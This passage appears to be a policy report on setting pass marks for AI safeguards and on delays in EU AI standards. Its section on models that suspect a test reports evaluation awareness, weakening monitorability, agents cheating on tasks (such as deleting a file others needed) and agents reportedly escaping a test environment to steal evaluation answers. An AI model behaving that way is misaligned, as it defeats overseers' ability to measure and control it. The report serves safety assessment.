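A more sensible unit might be a team of attackers with a fixed budget. A standard could require that skilled teams with 200 hours each fail to get useful help. This would account for what each team learns as it works, but few teams have the expertise needed for the test. If 30 teams all failed, the upper bound on the share of such teams that would succeed would be about 10%. In the earlier calculation, safeguards could fail against at most one team in 1,000, and testing this would take about 3,000 teams.

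Testers can also measure how much effort it takes to find a first reliable way past a model's safeguards. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, compared two models released six months apart. The expert time AISI needed to find a general way past safeguards against biological misuse rose from 10 minutes for the earlier model to over 7 hours for the later one. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, measured effort in money. It tested four models under identical conditions and estimated what an attacker would have to pay to reliably get each one to assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each under $300, while the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests.

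These measures suit adaptive attackers better than a failure rate does, and a committee could set a pass mark in hours or dollars. But when a safeguard holds, the result shows only that these particular testers failed to break it. The cost of breaking it is also mostly a one-off. If the first attacker spends $50,000 and publishes the method, the next can use it for almost nothing. A pass mark based on effort would therefore also need to specify how quickly the developer must detect and fix a break.

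### How the limit depends on the threat

Even if testers could measure the failure rate perfectly, the committee would still have to decide what rate was acceptable. If *N* is the number of serious attempts a year, *q* the chance that a successful attempt leads to a catastrophe, and *T* the number of catastrophes a year that society will tolerate, the highest acceptable failure rate is *T*/(*N* × *q*). The earlier calculation with 20 teams of attackers is one case of this formula.

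For example, suppose there are 50,000 attempts a year and the tolerance is one catastrophe in 1,000 years. If one success in a million leads to a catastrophe, safeguards can fail on 2% of attempts. If one in 10,000 does, they can fail on only 0.02%. A 100-fold change in the estimate of *q* therefore changes the pass mark 100-fold. Experts could easily disagree by that much about what an attacker would do after getting a dangerous answer, since most of the remaining work happens in a laboratory, where no filter can detect it. Better testing of safeguards would not narrow this disagreement.

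The other two quantities change too. A company that gains ten times as many users may face about ten times as many attackers, and its safeguards would then have to fail a tenth as often to keep the risk the same. Society may also want a catastrophe that kills a million people to be much rarer than one that kills a thousand. A fixed limit such as 1 in 10,000 relies on assumptions about all these quantities, which is the main reason Campos and colleagues want thresholds to be derived from an explicit risk tolerance.

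The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models asks developers to add a safety margin. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the margin should allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out everything the model can do, and attackers who get around the safeguards. They note that developers' thresholds often lack such a margin. If the acceptable failure rate were 1 in 1,000 and the committee thought its tests could be wrong by a factor of ten, it would set the limit at 1 in 10,000, and a test with no failures would need 30,000 attempts instead of 3,000.

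### Tests and standards that exist

Several organisations already publish methods for testing AI safeguards, or scores from such tests, and China has set pass marks for AI-generated content. The proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8 would be a test-method standard covering benchmarking and red teaming of generative AI. It could help regulators compare developers but would not set a pass mark.

The AILuminate benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and universities, goes further. Version 1.0, released in December 2024, gives chatbots one of five grades, from "Poor" to "Excellent", based on how often they respond unsafely across twelve kinds of hazard, including weapons of mass destruction. An "Excellent" system must respond unsafely less than 0.1% of the time. The other grades compare a system with a set of reference models, so "Good" means roughly as safe as some existing models.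 A regulator could adopt a grade as a pass mark, but the evidence for the weapons category would be weak. The official test uses about 12,000 hidden prompts, or around 1,000 per hazard. Even if a system responded safely to all 1,000, the 95% confidence limit on its true rate of unsafe responses would be 0.3%. Version 1.0 also does not simulate an attacker who keeps trying.

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user with little supervision. Its publisher, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), also arranges insurance for companies that use AI. The 2025 version required outside experts to test for harmful outputs at least every three months, and called for safeguards against catastrophic misuse. These requirements are more concrete than those of ISO/IEC 42001. But AIUC-1 does not seem to set a maximum success rate for attackers, so it mostly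 requires companies to test and to have certain safeguards.

AIUC benefits commercially if companies and insurers adopt its standard, but an insurer that pays for accidents has a good reason to want tests that predict them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites the precedent of Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity. Its lead author works for AIUC, and several co-authors work for insurers. The paper proposes using test scores to help set premiums, because AI changes too fast for insurers to rely on past claims.

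Insurers' incentive is much weaker for catastrophes, because an insurer that will not pay for a pandemic gains little financially from a strict pass mark for pandemic safeguards. Trout and colleagues think ordinary insurance cannot cover risks such as biological weapons and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. They suggest special institutions, which could include government backstops and a mutual insurer for frontier developers.

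China's national standard on basic security for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, sets pass marks. A tester draws at least 300 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. It must also refuse no more than 5% of a set of questions that it should answer. The second limit is a good idea, because a filter that blocked every question about biology would otherwise get a perfect score. The standard mainly concerns content, such as political material, discrimination and infringements of other people's rights. The 95% requirement would be far too loose for questions about weapons, since a 5% failure rate over 50,000 attempts a year would mean 2,500 successes.

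Whether a model passes also depends on the sample. A model that answers 15 of 300 questions it should refuse just meets a 5% limit, but a model with a true rate of 7% would still pass about one time in ten. A committee worried about catastrophe should apply the limit to the upper bound of the confidence interval instead of the observed rate, which would force developers to run more tests or build better safeguards.

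FAR.AI launched a "Minimal Standard for Safeguards" with its leaderboard, and describes the standard as a minimum built entirely from defences that developers already use. This resembles a prescriptive design standard. Its advantage is that a company can hardly call a defence impractical when its competitors use it. But FAR.AI is a research organisation, not a recognised standards body, and defences that are common today may still be too weak.

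| Item | Method | Score | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8 | Benchmarking and red teaming | No | No |
| AILuminate 1.0 | Hidden prompts in twelve hazard categories | Five grades | Only if a regulator or customer adopts a grade |
| AIUC-1 (2025) | Regular outside testing | No common score | Required tests and safeguards, apparently no maximum failure rate |
| AISI safeguard evaluations | Attacks by experts | Time to find a general break | No |
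| FAR.AI leaderboard | Attacks under identical conditions | Cost of a reliable break | No, but a separate list of minimum defences |
| Gray Swan tracker | Private tests and public contests | Success rate per attempt | No |
| GB/T 45654-2025 (China) | Sampled questions and answers | Refusal rate and share of acceptable answers | Yes, mainly for content |

As of early December 2026, no recognised standard appears to set a performance level for safeguards against catastrophic misuse or loss of control, though a national standard that has received little attention abroad could be an exception. Frontier developers currently have no common pass mark. In April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues described developers applying their thresholds in different ways.

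### Comparable scores without a limit

Gray Swan's tracker comes closest to the measurements that a performance standard would need. It gives the chance that a single attempt gets a model to help with biological or chemical weapons. The attacks come from Gray Swan's public contests, and the test questions are private so that developers cannot train on them. By early December, Gray Swan had tested 54 models. The rates for biological and chemical weapons, respectively, were 2.9% and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 3.3% and 2.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol, and 6.2% and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon.

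A customer could reasonably conclude that GPT-6.2 Astra resisted these attacks better than Gemini 4 Neon. But all three models would exceed developer B's limit of 1 in 100, which earlier looked far too loose. They still may not be dangerous, because the tracker uses attacks from contests, which probably succeed more often than a real attacker's typical attempt. The tracker also counts safeguard failures, not harm, and an answer that counts as a break may be little help to someone trying to make a weapon.

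A pass mark makes sense only for a specified set of attacks. If a committee allowed at most 1% of attacks to succeed, developers would argue for testing with weaker attacks and safety researchers for stronger ones, and the choice of attacks could matter more than the limit. A committee setting a helmet standard faces similar arguments about the speed of the drop test, but it can study real crashes to see how hard heads hit the ground.

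For loss of control, Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan tests each model on 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

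A difference that large is surely real, but small differences are less certain. The description implies at least 125 runs per model. If there were only 125, one cheating run would give a rate of 0.8% with an upper bound of nearly 4%, so the test could not distinguish GPT-6.2 Astra from GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored 1.1%. It is also unclear how well cheating on a storage task predicts resistance to shutdown. Something in training might cause both, or a model might be careless with files but always comply with shutdown.

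### Models that suspect a test

Unlike a weapons filter, a model might behave differently because it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a test in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which is a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This does not show that the model behaved better as a result. If it did, the measured rate of bad behaviour would be too low, and more runs would not correct the error, because even thirty thousand trials without bad behaviour would show only that the model behaves well when it suspects a test.

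Volkswagen's cars had a similar effect on emissions tests, and regulators responded by measuring exhaust on the road. An AI developer can likewise monitor its models during real work. The developer often uses one model to read another's actions and written reasoning, and stops the second model if something looks wrong. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many such techniques as poorly understood. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used AISI's tests of new models to track the properties that make monitoring possible, and found many weakening, some faster than expected. If a standard relied on reading a model's reasoning, its test method could therefore stop working even though its text had not changed.

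Tested models have also interfered with tests more directly. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reported that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents' score on that evaluation would be hard to interpret, although the break-in is fairly good evidence of their abilities.

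Developers currently deal with this uncertainty by making an argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses words such as "unlikely" and "low" instead of failure rates. It draws on experience with earlier models, training experiments, how Anthropic trained its current models and tests of their behaviour to argue that the models do not have severe, pervasive misalignment (harmful aims across many situations) that Anthropic has failed to notice. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

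METR reviewed that argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions.

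The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited gets weaker with each new model. Once models are capable enough to cause a catastrophe, safeguards will have to keep the risk low, and someone will have to measure how well they work. The October review suggests that safeguards against loss of control cannot yet be measured reliably enough to set a pass mark.

More access helps but may not settle the question. Anthropic shared a private version of its report and extensive other data with METR for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for speeding up AI research. If well-informed reviewers cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, a committee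 should probably rewrite the threshold before making it a legal benchmark. Anthropic had itself updated the AI research threshold, and the one for new biological and chemical weapons, since its previous risk report.

### What researchers have not settled

Ziosi and colleagues sort the open problems in managing frontier AI risk by whether they reflect a lack of scientific or technical consensus, a poor fit with established risk management, or poor implementation. They classify the problem of tying risk criteria to actual harm as a poor fit with established methods, and companies' inconsistent use of criteria as poor implementation. They do not attribute problems in setting or applying risk criteria to a lack of consensus. This suggests that a committee could learn a good deal from aviation about the form of a pass mark, even though frontier AI lacks the accident record that aviation used to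 set its numerical one.

They find less agreement about whether particular safeguards work. The problems they attribute to a lack of consensus include whether changes to a model last and whether developers can reliably steer its behaviour. For example, developers can use "unlearning" to suppress a dangerous ability, but determined users can often bring it back. A test on the day of release might find no sign of an ability that reappears in a test a month later. The committee would need to know how long a result stays valid, which nobody can yet say reliably.

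Removing dangerous material before training may be easier to verify, because testers could check whether the model knows the relevant biology instead of trying to predict every attack on a filter. Ziosi and colleagues describe emerging evidence that models trained on filtered data can robustly lack knowledge in complex scientific domains, although filtering works less well for simple tendencies such as rudeness. Safety engineers also usually prefer removing a hazard to guarding against it. Testers would still have to consider whether a user could supply the missing knowledge, and the developer would have to accept a model that was less useful to biologists.

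They also warn that red-team testing depends on the testers' skill and often lacks consistent rigour. Two red teams testing the same model might get results that differ by a factor of ten, whereas two competent laboratories drop-testing the same helmet should get nearly the same result. A committee could measure this difference by having several teams test one model independently before it decides how precise a pass mark can be.

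### A minimum that testers could check now

A committee can recognise that some safeguards are too weak without knowing how good safeguards must be. For a model that could substantially help an attacker, safeguards are inadequate under any plausible estimate of the threat if less than $300 of effort gets the model to help reliably with a chemical weapon, or if one in ten attempts from a standard set of attacks succeeds. Testers can establish results like these quickly, and uncertainty about future attacks only makes the safeguards look worse.

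The committee could therefore set a minimum standard and require every frontier developer to meet it, without treating a pass as proof of adequacy. Suppose the upper bound on the failure rate had to be below 1% in tests using attacks that an independent laboratory keeps secret. A developer with no failures in 300 genuinely different attempts would pass, and one with a true failure rate of 3% would almost certainly fail. Developers that passed would still have to explain why their remaining risk was acceptable, using estimates of how many people would attack and what a successful attack would lead to.

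Such a minimum would have helped with developer B. Its safeguards failed 0.4% of the time, so it would probably have passed, but the regulator could still have rejected its limit of 1 in 100. The standard would have to state that a pass does not create a presumption that the safeguards are adequate. Otherwise, developers could gradually come to treat the minimum as the target.

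## Whether standards bodies can write the rules in time

Even a minimum of that kind would need a committee to draft it, national bodies to vote on it and, to have legal effect in the EU, the European Commission to approve it. The EU's AI Act provides the best evidence of how long this takes. The Commission asked for standards in ten areas in May 2023, and by October 2026 it had approved one.

### The European timetable

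The European Commission sent CEN and CENELEC its request for standards on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's letter *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists areas including risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The Commission set the first deadline, April 2025, while the AI Act was still a proposal. The EU published the final text on 12 July 2024, which left JTC 21, the joint committee that writes the standards, only about nine months to work from it before the deadline.

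The committee missed that deadline. In April 2025, Kroet's *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed* reported that CEN-CENELEC now expected to finish in 2026 instead of August 2025. Although August 2025 was already out of reach, the Commission made it the new deadline when it updated its request in June, and the committee missed that one as well.

The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* reported in April 2025 that draft standards should reach public consultation one after another over the summer, but the first did not do so until 30 October.

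By then the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC had intervened. On 30 September they stopped registering new AI projects that did not directly support the Commission's request. In mid-October they adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls an exceptional package of measures, which aimed to make the standards available by the end of 2026. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then receive them for information and final comments. Each draft would still go through public enquiry, the stage at which national bodies collect comments and vote. If that vote was positive, CEN and CENELEC could publish the standard without the usual formal vote afterward, and the committee would deal with the comments in the next version.

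Some of the committee's experts raised concerns about these decisions, as ETUC reported in November, and the chair wrote an implementation plan to take account of them. The newsletter does not describe the concerns, but some experts may have objected that a small group could rewrite a draft they had spent two years on. Another possible concern is that a national body might discover during the enquiry that a test was easy to cheat. Normally the committee could fix the test before the final vote, but under the new procedure it might publish the flawed test and correct it in the next edition. The Commission can still refuse to cite a bad standard, which provides some protection.

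The EU then postponed the legal deadlines. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed applying the rules for high-risk AI systems only once standards and other support were available. Parliament and the Council adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 29 May 2026. It postponed the rules for listed uses, such as hiring and critical infrastructure, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament briefing on the Act gives the missing standards as one reason for the delay. Changing the law took about six months, much less time than JTC 21 had already spent on any of the main drafts.

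CEN and CENELEC adopted the first of the requested standards, EN 18286:2026, on 12 July 2026. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. The citation came nearly three years and five months after the request and about 18 months after the first deadline.

### What EN 18286 covers

EN 18286 is a new quality-management standard for companies that provide AI systems, mainly high-risk ones. Its subject is narrower than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* suggested when it announced the standard with the words "This standard changes everything." The standard requires a provider to have a strategy for complying with the EU AI Act, procedures for designing and testing each system, rules for handling data, monitoring after sale and a way to report serious incidents to the authorities.

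EN 18286 is stricter than ISO/IEC 42001 in some respects. *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026), slides from the certifier BSI, explains that the provider must keep evidence for each AI system, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 mostly concerns the organisation. The two standards also differ on how controls are chosen. *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* (Smith) notes that a standard of this kind must not leave arbitrary decisions to the provider, such as which controls to select from a list.

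EN 18286 also gives "quality" an unusual meaning. It defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, including those on health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas ordinary quality management defines it as meeting the requirements of customers and other interested parties. A hiring program that satisfies employers could therefore be of poor quality under EN 18286 if it unlawfully rejects older applicants.

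But EN 18286 mainly covers Article 17 of the Act, on quality management. It is not a risk-management system, as Naderi and colleagues stress, or a procedure for assessing whether a product conforms to the Act. A provider has to test its hiring program, and it will need other standards for how to manage the risks or measure the program's accuracy. Every harmonised standard has an annex that links its clauses to particular provisions of the law, and the presumption of conformity applies only to what those links cover. A provider that follows EN 18286 perfectly still has to show by other means that it meets Article 9 on risk management and Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

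Naderi and colleagues conclude that providers whose systems are not high-risk can still use EN 18286 as a management tool, but not as proof of regulatory conformity. They judged that an auditor could fully assess about 47% of the clauses for these providers, that 37% would need reinterpretation, and that the remaining 16% would lose their content because they depend on legal duties the providers do not have. Developer B, whose limit allowed 1 attack in 100 to succeed, could adopt the standard for its chatbot and would probably keep better records as a result, but nothing in a quality-management standard of this kind would require it to change the limit.

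### Why ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit

The European Commission assessed ISO/IEC 42001 against Article 17 and ruled it unsuitable, although accepting the standard could have saved a lot of time. In a February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission cited two "foundational differences", one in the meaning of risk and the other in the overall objective of the management system.

ISO/IEC 42001, like ISO 31000, includes good outcomes in its definition of risk, whereas the AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. If a hospital buys a diagnostic program, the chance that it saves more money than expected is a risk under the standard but not under the Act. Their aims also differ. According to the scope statement reproduced in iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, the standard is meant to help an organisation use AI responsibly "in pursuing its objectives", while the Act aims to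 protect the people an AI system affects.

In BSI's comparison, ISO/IEC 42001 also has no counterpart to the Act's requirements on reporting serious incidents or communicating with authorities, and its data controls are optional. According to ETUC, JTC 21 had already declined in 2024 to develop two key standards jointly with ISO/IEC. Working separately took longer, but a joint text might well have had the same mismatch with the law.

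Separately, CEN and CENELEC held an enquiry from 20 November 2025 to 12 February 2026 on adopting ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged as a European standard. Adoption lets buyers and suppliers in different European countries refer to the same document in a contract, but it does not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. That would require the Commission to cite the standard, and the Commission has already found it unsuitable for Article 17. A company could still truthfully advertise a certificate to a "European standard for AI management", and customers might assume that this showed compliance with the Act.

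### The drafts still to come

The December 2025 edition of ETUC's newsletter gives the most detailed public account of the other requested standards.

| Draft | Subject | Position in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Experts were finishing a review of more than 400 requests to reconsider the text |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Enquiry planned for 23 January 2026 |
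| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Enquiry planned for 11 February 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Comprehensive redraft after a Commission review |
| prEN 18284 | Data | Working draft due around the end of the year, with more contributors needed |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Working draft due around the end of the year |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | Editorial team relaunched, with enquiry planned by February 2026 |

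In July 2026 Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, still listed nearly all of these as under development. It divides prEN 18229 into three parts, on logging, transparency and human oversight. Its list of major drafts no longer includes accuracy and robustness, but BSI's slides from the same month show them as part 2 of prEN 18229. The committee was apparently still reorganising the drafts three years after the request. As of October 2026, CEN and CENELEC had published none of them.

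EN 18286 took almost a year from the start of its enquiry to its citation in the Official Journal. At that pace, a draft that entered enquiry in December 2026 would be cited in about November 2027, which would give companies a few weeks to adapt before the first high-risk rules apply on 2 December 2027.

The draft on risk management, prEN 18228, matters most for the question of adequate safeguards. Article 9 of the AI Act requires that the risk remaining after a provider's precautions be "judged to be acceptable", but it does not set an acceptable level. The committee could set one, prescribe a method for setting one, or leave the judgement to the provider as ISO/IEC 42001 does. It is unclear which option the committee has chosen, because JTC 21's working documents are confidential and its public updates cover the draft's progress but not its treatment of residual risk.

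The standard seems unlikely to set a single numerical level of acceptable risk, because it has to cover both software that ranks job applicants and software that helps control a power grid, and no figure would make sense for both. But the Commission's checklist for assessing drafts requires a harmonised standard to be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. A clause that let each provider pick its own acceptable risk would fit badly with that requirement. The committee might compromise by requiring providers to justify their limits, much as the reasoned-case view recommends.

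ETUC also reports that the working group set aside earlier contributions to a catalogue of risks to finish the main text sooner. The group planned to return to the catalogue in 2026. Luxembourg's list includes a technical report with a checklist of AI risks, which would give information but set no requirements. Under time pressure, the committee kept the general procedure and postponed the list of specific dangers, which would probably have been more useful to a provider that had overlooked one.

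### No request for frontier models

Even when finished, JTC 21's standards would mostly not apply to catastrophic misuse of a frontier model. The Act classifies a system as high-risk according to its use. If a software company builds a program for screening job applicants on top of developer B's model, the program is high-risk, so the company must check it for bias, keep logs and allow for human oversight. None of these requirements would reveal whether the underlying model can help someone make a biological weapon. Developer B's own chatbot might not be high-risk, since answering general questions is not one of the listed uses.

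The Act deals with general-purpose models in a separate chapter, which would give their developers the same presumption of conformity for following a harmonised standard. The Commission had not requested such a standard by October 2026, so none is on the way, and developers have only the voluntary code of practice.

If the Commission requested standards in December 2026 and the work took as long as EN 18286 did from request to citation, the first standard would have legal effect in about May 2030. A more generous estimate counts EN 18286's time only from October 2024, when CEN and CENELEC approved the project. That gives two years, which would put the new standard at the end of 2028. If developers released a new generation of models every six months, the standard would arrive four to seven generations after the request.

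As a fallback, the AI Act lets the Commission adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications. Smith notes that the Commission may develop them if standards bodies miss their deadlines. The bodies have no deadline for general-purpose models, because there has been no request for standards. They have missed two deadlines for high-risk systems, but even there the Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it was not planning common specifications and might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

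Waiting is reasonable in some respects, because testers cannot yet measure some safeguards reliably, a standard written too early could give legal protection to weak ones, and a voluntary code is easier to revise. But the long lead time is a strong reason not to wait. If the Commission requests a standard only after the science is settled, the standard will arrive two or three years later. The Commission could ask now for test methods and for a minimum that rules out plainly weak safeguards, and leave the rest until later.

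Much would depend on the wording of the request. Under the Commission's checklist, tests must be reproducible and requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of the company. These criteria favour substantive technical standards over management-system standards. EN 18286 is mostly about management because Article 17 requires a management system. In a request for standards on frontier models, the Commission could ask for measured results, provided it found a basis for them in the Act's rules for those models.

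### Why the work is late

At JTC 21's plenary meeting in November 2025, Commission representatives said that a shortage of technical expertise largely explained the delays. About 200 people from 22 European countries had registered for the meeting, but the committee needs people who understand machine learning, can write requirements that an inspector can check, and have employers willing to pay for their time. The working group on data openly asked for more contributions. Slides in a Council of the EU document include a request that national standards organisations support newly appointed experts and make sure their comments are of high quality, which suggests that the quality of some comments had been a problem.

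Money can help with this. The Commission's *General FAQ* reports that one EU programme has given over €7 million to more than 900 standards experts, and that its next call will focus on AI. Money would help less with standards for frontier safeguards, because few people know how to test a model's defences against biological misuse, and many of them work for the developers whose products those standards would cover.

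Reaching consensus has also taken a long time. CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act* reports that two drafts from the working group responsible for risk and quality management received a substantial number of comments in internal ballots in June 2025. There were later about 400 requests to reconsider the risk-management text, which would have taken 100 hours of meetings at 15 minutes each. Many of those requests may have improved the draft. Wider participation usually slows a committee, and trade unions and consumer groups add to the workload as well as companies. ETUC's experts, for example, prepared a set of comments for the June ballots.

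Novelty probably explains more than either of these. In February 2025, two months before the first deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope and structure of the standards, and how they fitted together. In late 2025 the Commission found the cybersecurity draft inadequate too. One would expect these problems when people write ten related standards for a new technology under a new law.

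The order in which the drafts progressed also fits this explanation. Quality management had plenty of precedents, including ISO 9001, ISO/IEC 42001 and the quality standard for medical devices. The working group agreed unanimously on the text of the quality management draft in October 2025, when the drafts on data and bias had not yet reached the working-draft stage. Familiar subjects need fewer specialists and cause fewer arguments, so the three explanations overlap.

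If this is right, a committee working on frontier AI would finish a management standard well before a performance standard. Regulators in a hurry would tend to adopt the management standard because it was available, regardless of the evidence about its effect on safety.

However, the prospects for a performance standard may be better than the European record suggests. JTC 21 had to cover ten subjects, many industries and thousands of companies, and its first deadline was never realistic. A standard on safeguards against biological misuse would cover one kind of danger and apply to perhaps a dozen developers. China has already published pass marks for generative AI, although they mainly concern content. A narrow standard could still take years, but not necessarily as long as the whole European programme.

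### Industry influence and closed meetings

Some critics think the main problem is who writes the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than ten people in European AI standard-setting, argued that companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei, IBM and Google were helping to create permissive standards that could hollow out the AI Act. According to the campaign group's figures, reported in Kroet's *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (2025), 55% of JTC 21's 143 members represented companies (54) or consultancies (24).

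The Commission disputes that industry dominates. It cites a survey, launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts on JTC 21. The two counts could both be accurate if the survey classed many consultants as independents, because companies had only 38% of the seats in the campaign group's count without the 24 consultants. It would then matter who pays the consultants, but outsiders cannot find out because the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them.

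The number of seats is also a poor measure of influence. A large company can pay someone to attend every meeting for three years. At a CEN-CENELEC (2026) event in January, ETUC complained in its slides that only "professional" standardisers can afford to take part. ETUC does not have 34 experts to put its case to the 34 national bodies that vote. It described its formal right to give an opinion on a draft as nice to have but with "limited teeth". ETUC receives an average of €366,000 a year from the EU for its work on standards in every field, which might pay for three or four full-time specialists.

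Industry influence seems to explain weak standards better than late ones. Companies that dislike the high-risk rules gained from the standards' delay, because the EU postponed the rules. But companies also want the legal certainty that a harmonised standard provides, and none of this evidence shows that any of them deliberately slowed the work. Outsiders can't check, because the committee's minutes and working documents are not public.

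Corporate Europe Observatory complained about this secrecy to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in 2025. The Commission replied that it does not hold a list of the experts' affiliations, and that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, saying they would exclude AI providers and deprive the committee of their expertise. In April 2026, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that important issues remained. The EU Court of Justice has ruled that the public must have access to finished harmonised standards, but has not decided whether this extends to minutes and lists of participants.

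On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her request concerns the conduct of CEN and CENELEC, the organisations that write the standards. The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to comply, and the Commission has described the internal procedures of CEN and CENELEC as their own affair.

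Greater openness would be particularly valuable for a standard with pass marks. If some experts argued for testing with weaker attacks, a regulator would want to know whether they worked for the developers that had to pass. The committee could quickly publish the experts' affiliations and the reasons for each number while keeping the attacks secret.

### The American project on frontier AI

A US project addresses the subject that the European request leaves out. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits organisations that write standards, announced the project on 16 June in *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). One of those organisations, the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), is running it under the title *Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI* (INCITS 594202x).

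The scope is close to what a regulator of catastrophic risk would want. It covers all aspects of managing the risks that the most advanced general-purpose systems pose to public safety and security, including help with cyberattacks and biological threats. INCITS invited industry, government, academia and civil society to take part. ANSI's announcement does not name the project's sponsors, but it quotes Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers. He was also due to chair a session on the project at ANSI's July conference, with experts from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley.

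| | JTC 21's work for the AI Act | INCITS 594202x |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | High-risk AI systems | Frontier AI |
| Catastrophic misuse | Not a focus | Central |
| Timetable | Target of late 2026, with one requested standard published by October | None announced |
| Levels of safety | None in the published quality-management standard, unclear for risk management | Not announced |
| Presumption of conformity in the EU | Yes, once the Commission cites a standard | No |

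ANSI has not announced whether the framework will set levels or only processes, though the title suggests processes. Rohit Israni, who chairs the INCITS committee on AI, said it would provide "essential guardrails", but people often use "guardrails" for any kind of safety measure, so his remark is weak evidence of fixed limits.

INCITS has some advantages over JTC 21. It does not have to match the articles of a new law or win over 34 national bodies, and it can start from the safety frameworks that a dozen developers have already published. Starting from those frameworks could also limit what it produces, because even the best existing practice is much stronger on governance than on tolerances and thresholds, as the ratings by Stelling and colleagues showed. A committee that codified what developers already do would probably write a good management standard that set few tolerances or thresholds.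 It could improve on this by requiring developers to state their own limits and publish their reasons, even if its members could not agree on a common limit.

The ISO and IEC committee on AI is also developing a technical specification on red teaming, ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, and guidance on the risks of generative AI. The red-teaming specification and the proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8 could together give INCITS or a future European committee a common way to measure safeguards, so that it would only have to agree on the pass mark.

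### Updating the test without rewriting the standard

A standard does not have to change every time attackers change their methods. The World Health Organization recommends strains for flu vaccines twice a year because the virus keeps changing, but the rules for making and checking the vaccines stay much the same. Similarly, a standard for misuse safeguards could keep the same test procedure and statistics while an independent laboratory chooses the attacks and replaces them every month.

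This would let a committee spend two years on the parts that change slowly. It would also make the laboratory very powerful, because it could choose harder attacks and so fail a developer that had passed the month before, even though neither the safeguards nor the standard had changed. The Commission might hesitate to give legal effect to a test whose contents it had not seen, and its checklist requires tests to be reproducible. The laboratory could partly address these problems by publishing attacks it no longer used and by letting a second laboratory repeat a sample of its tests in confidence.

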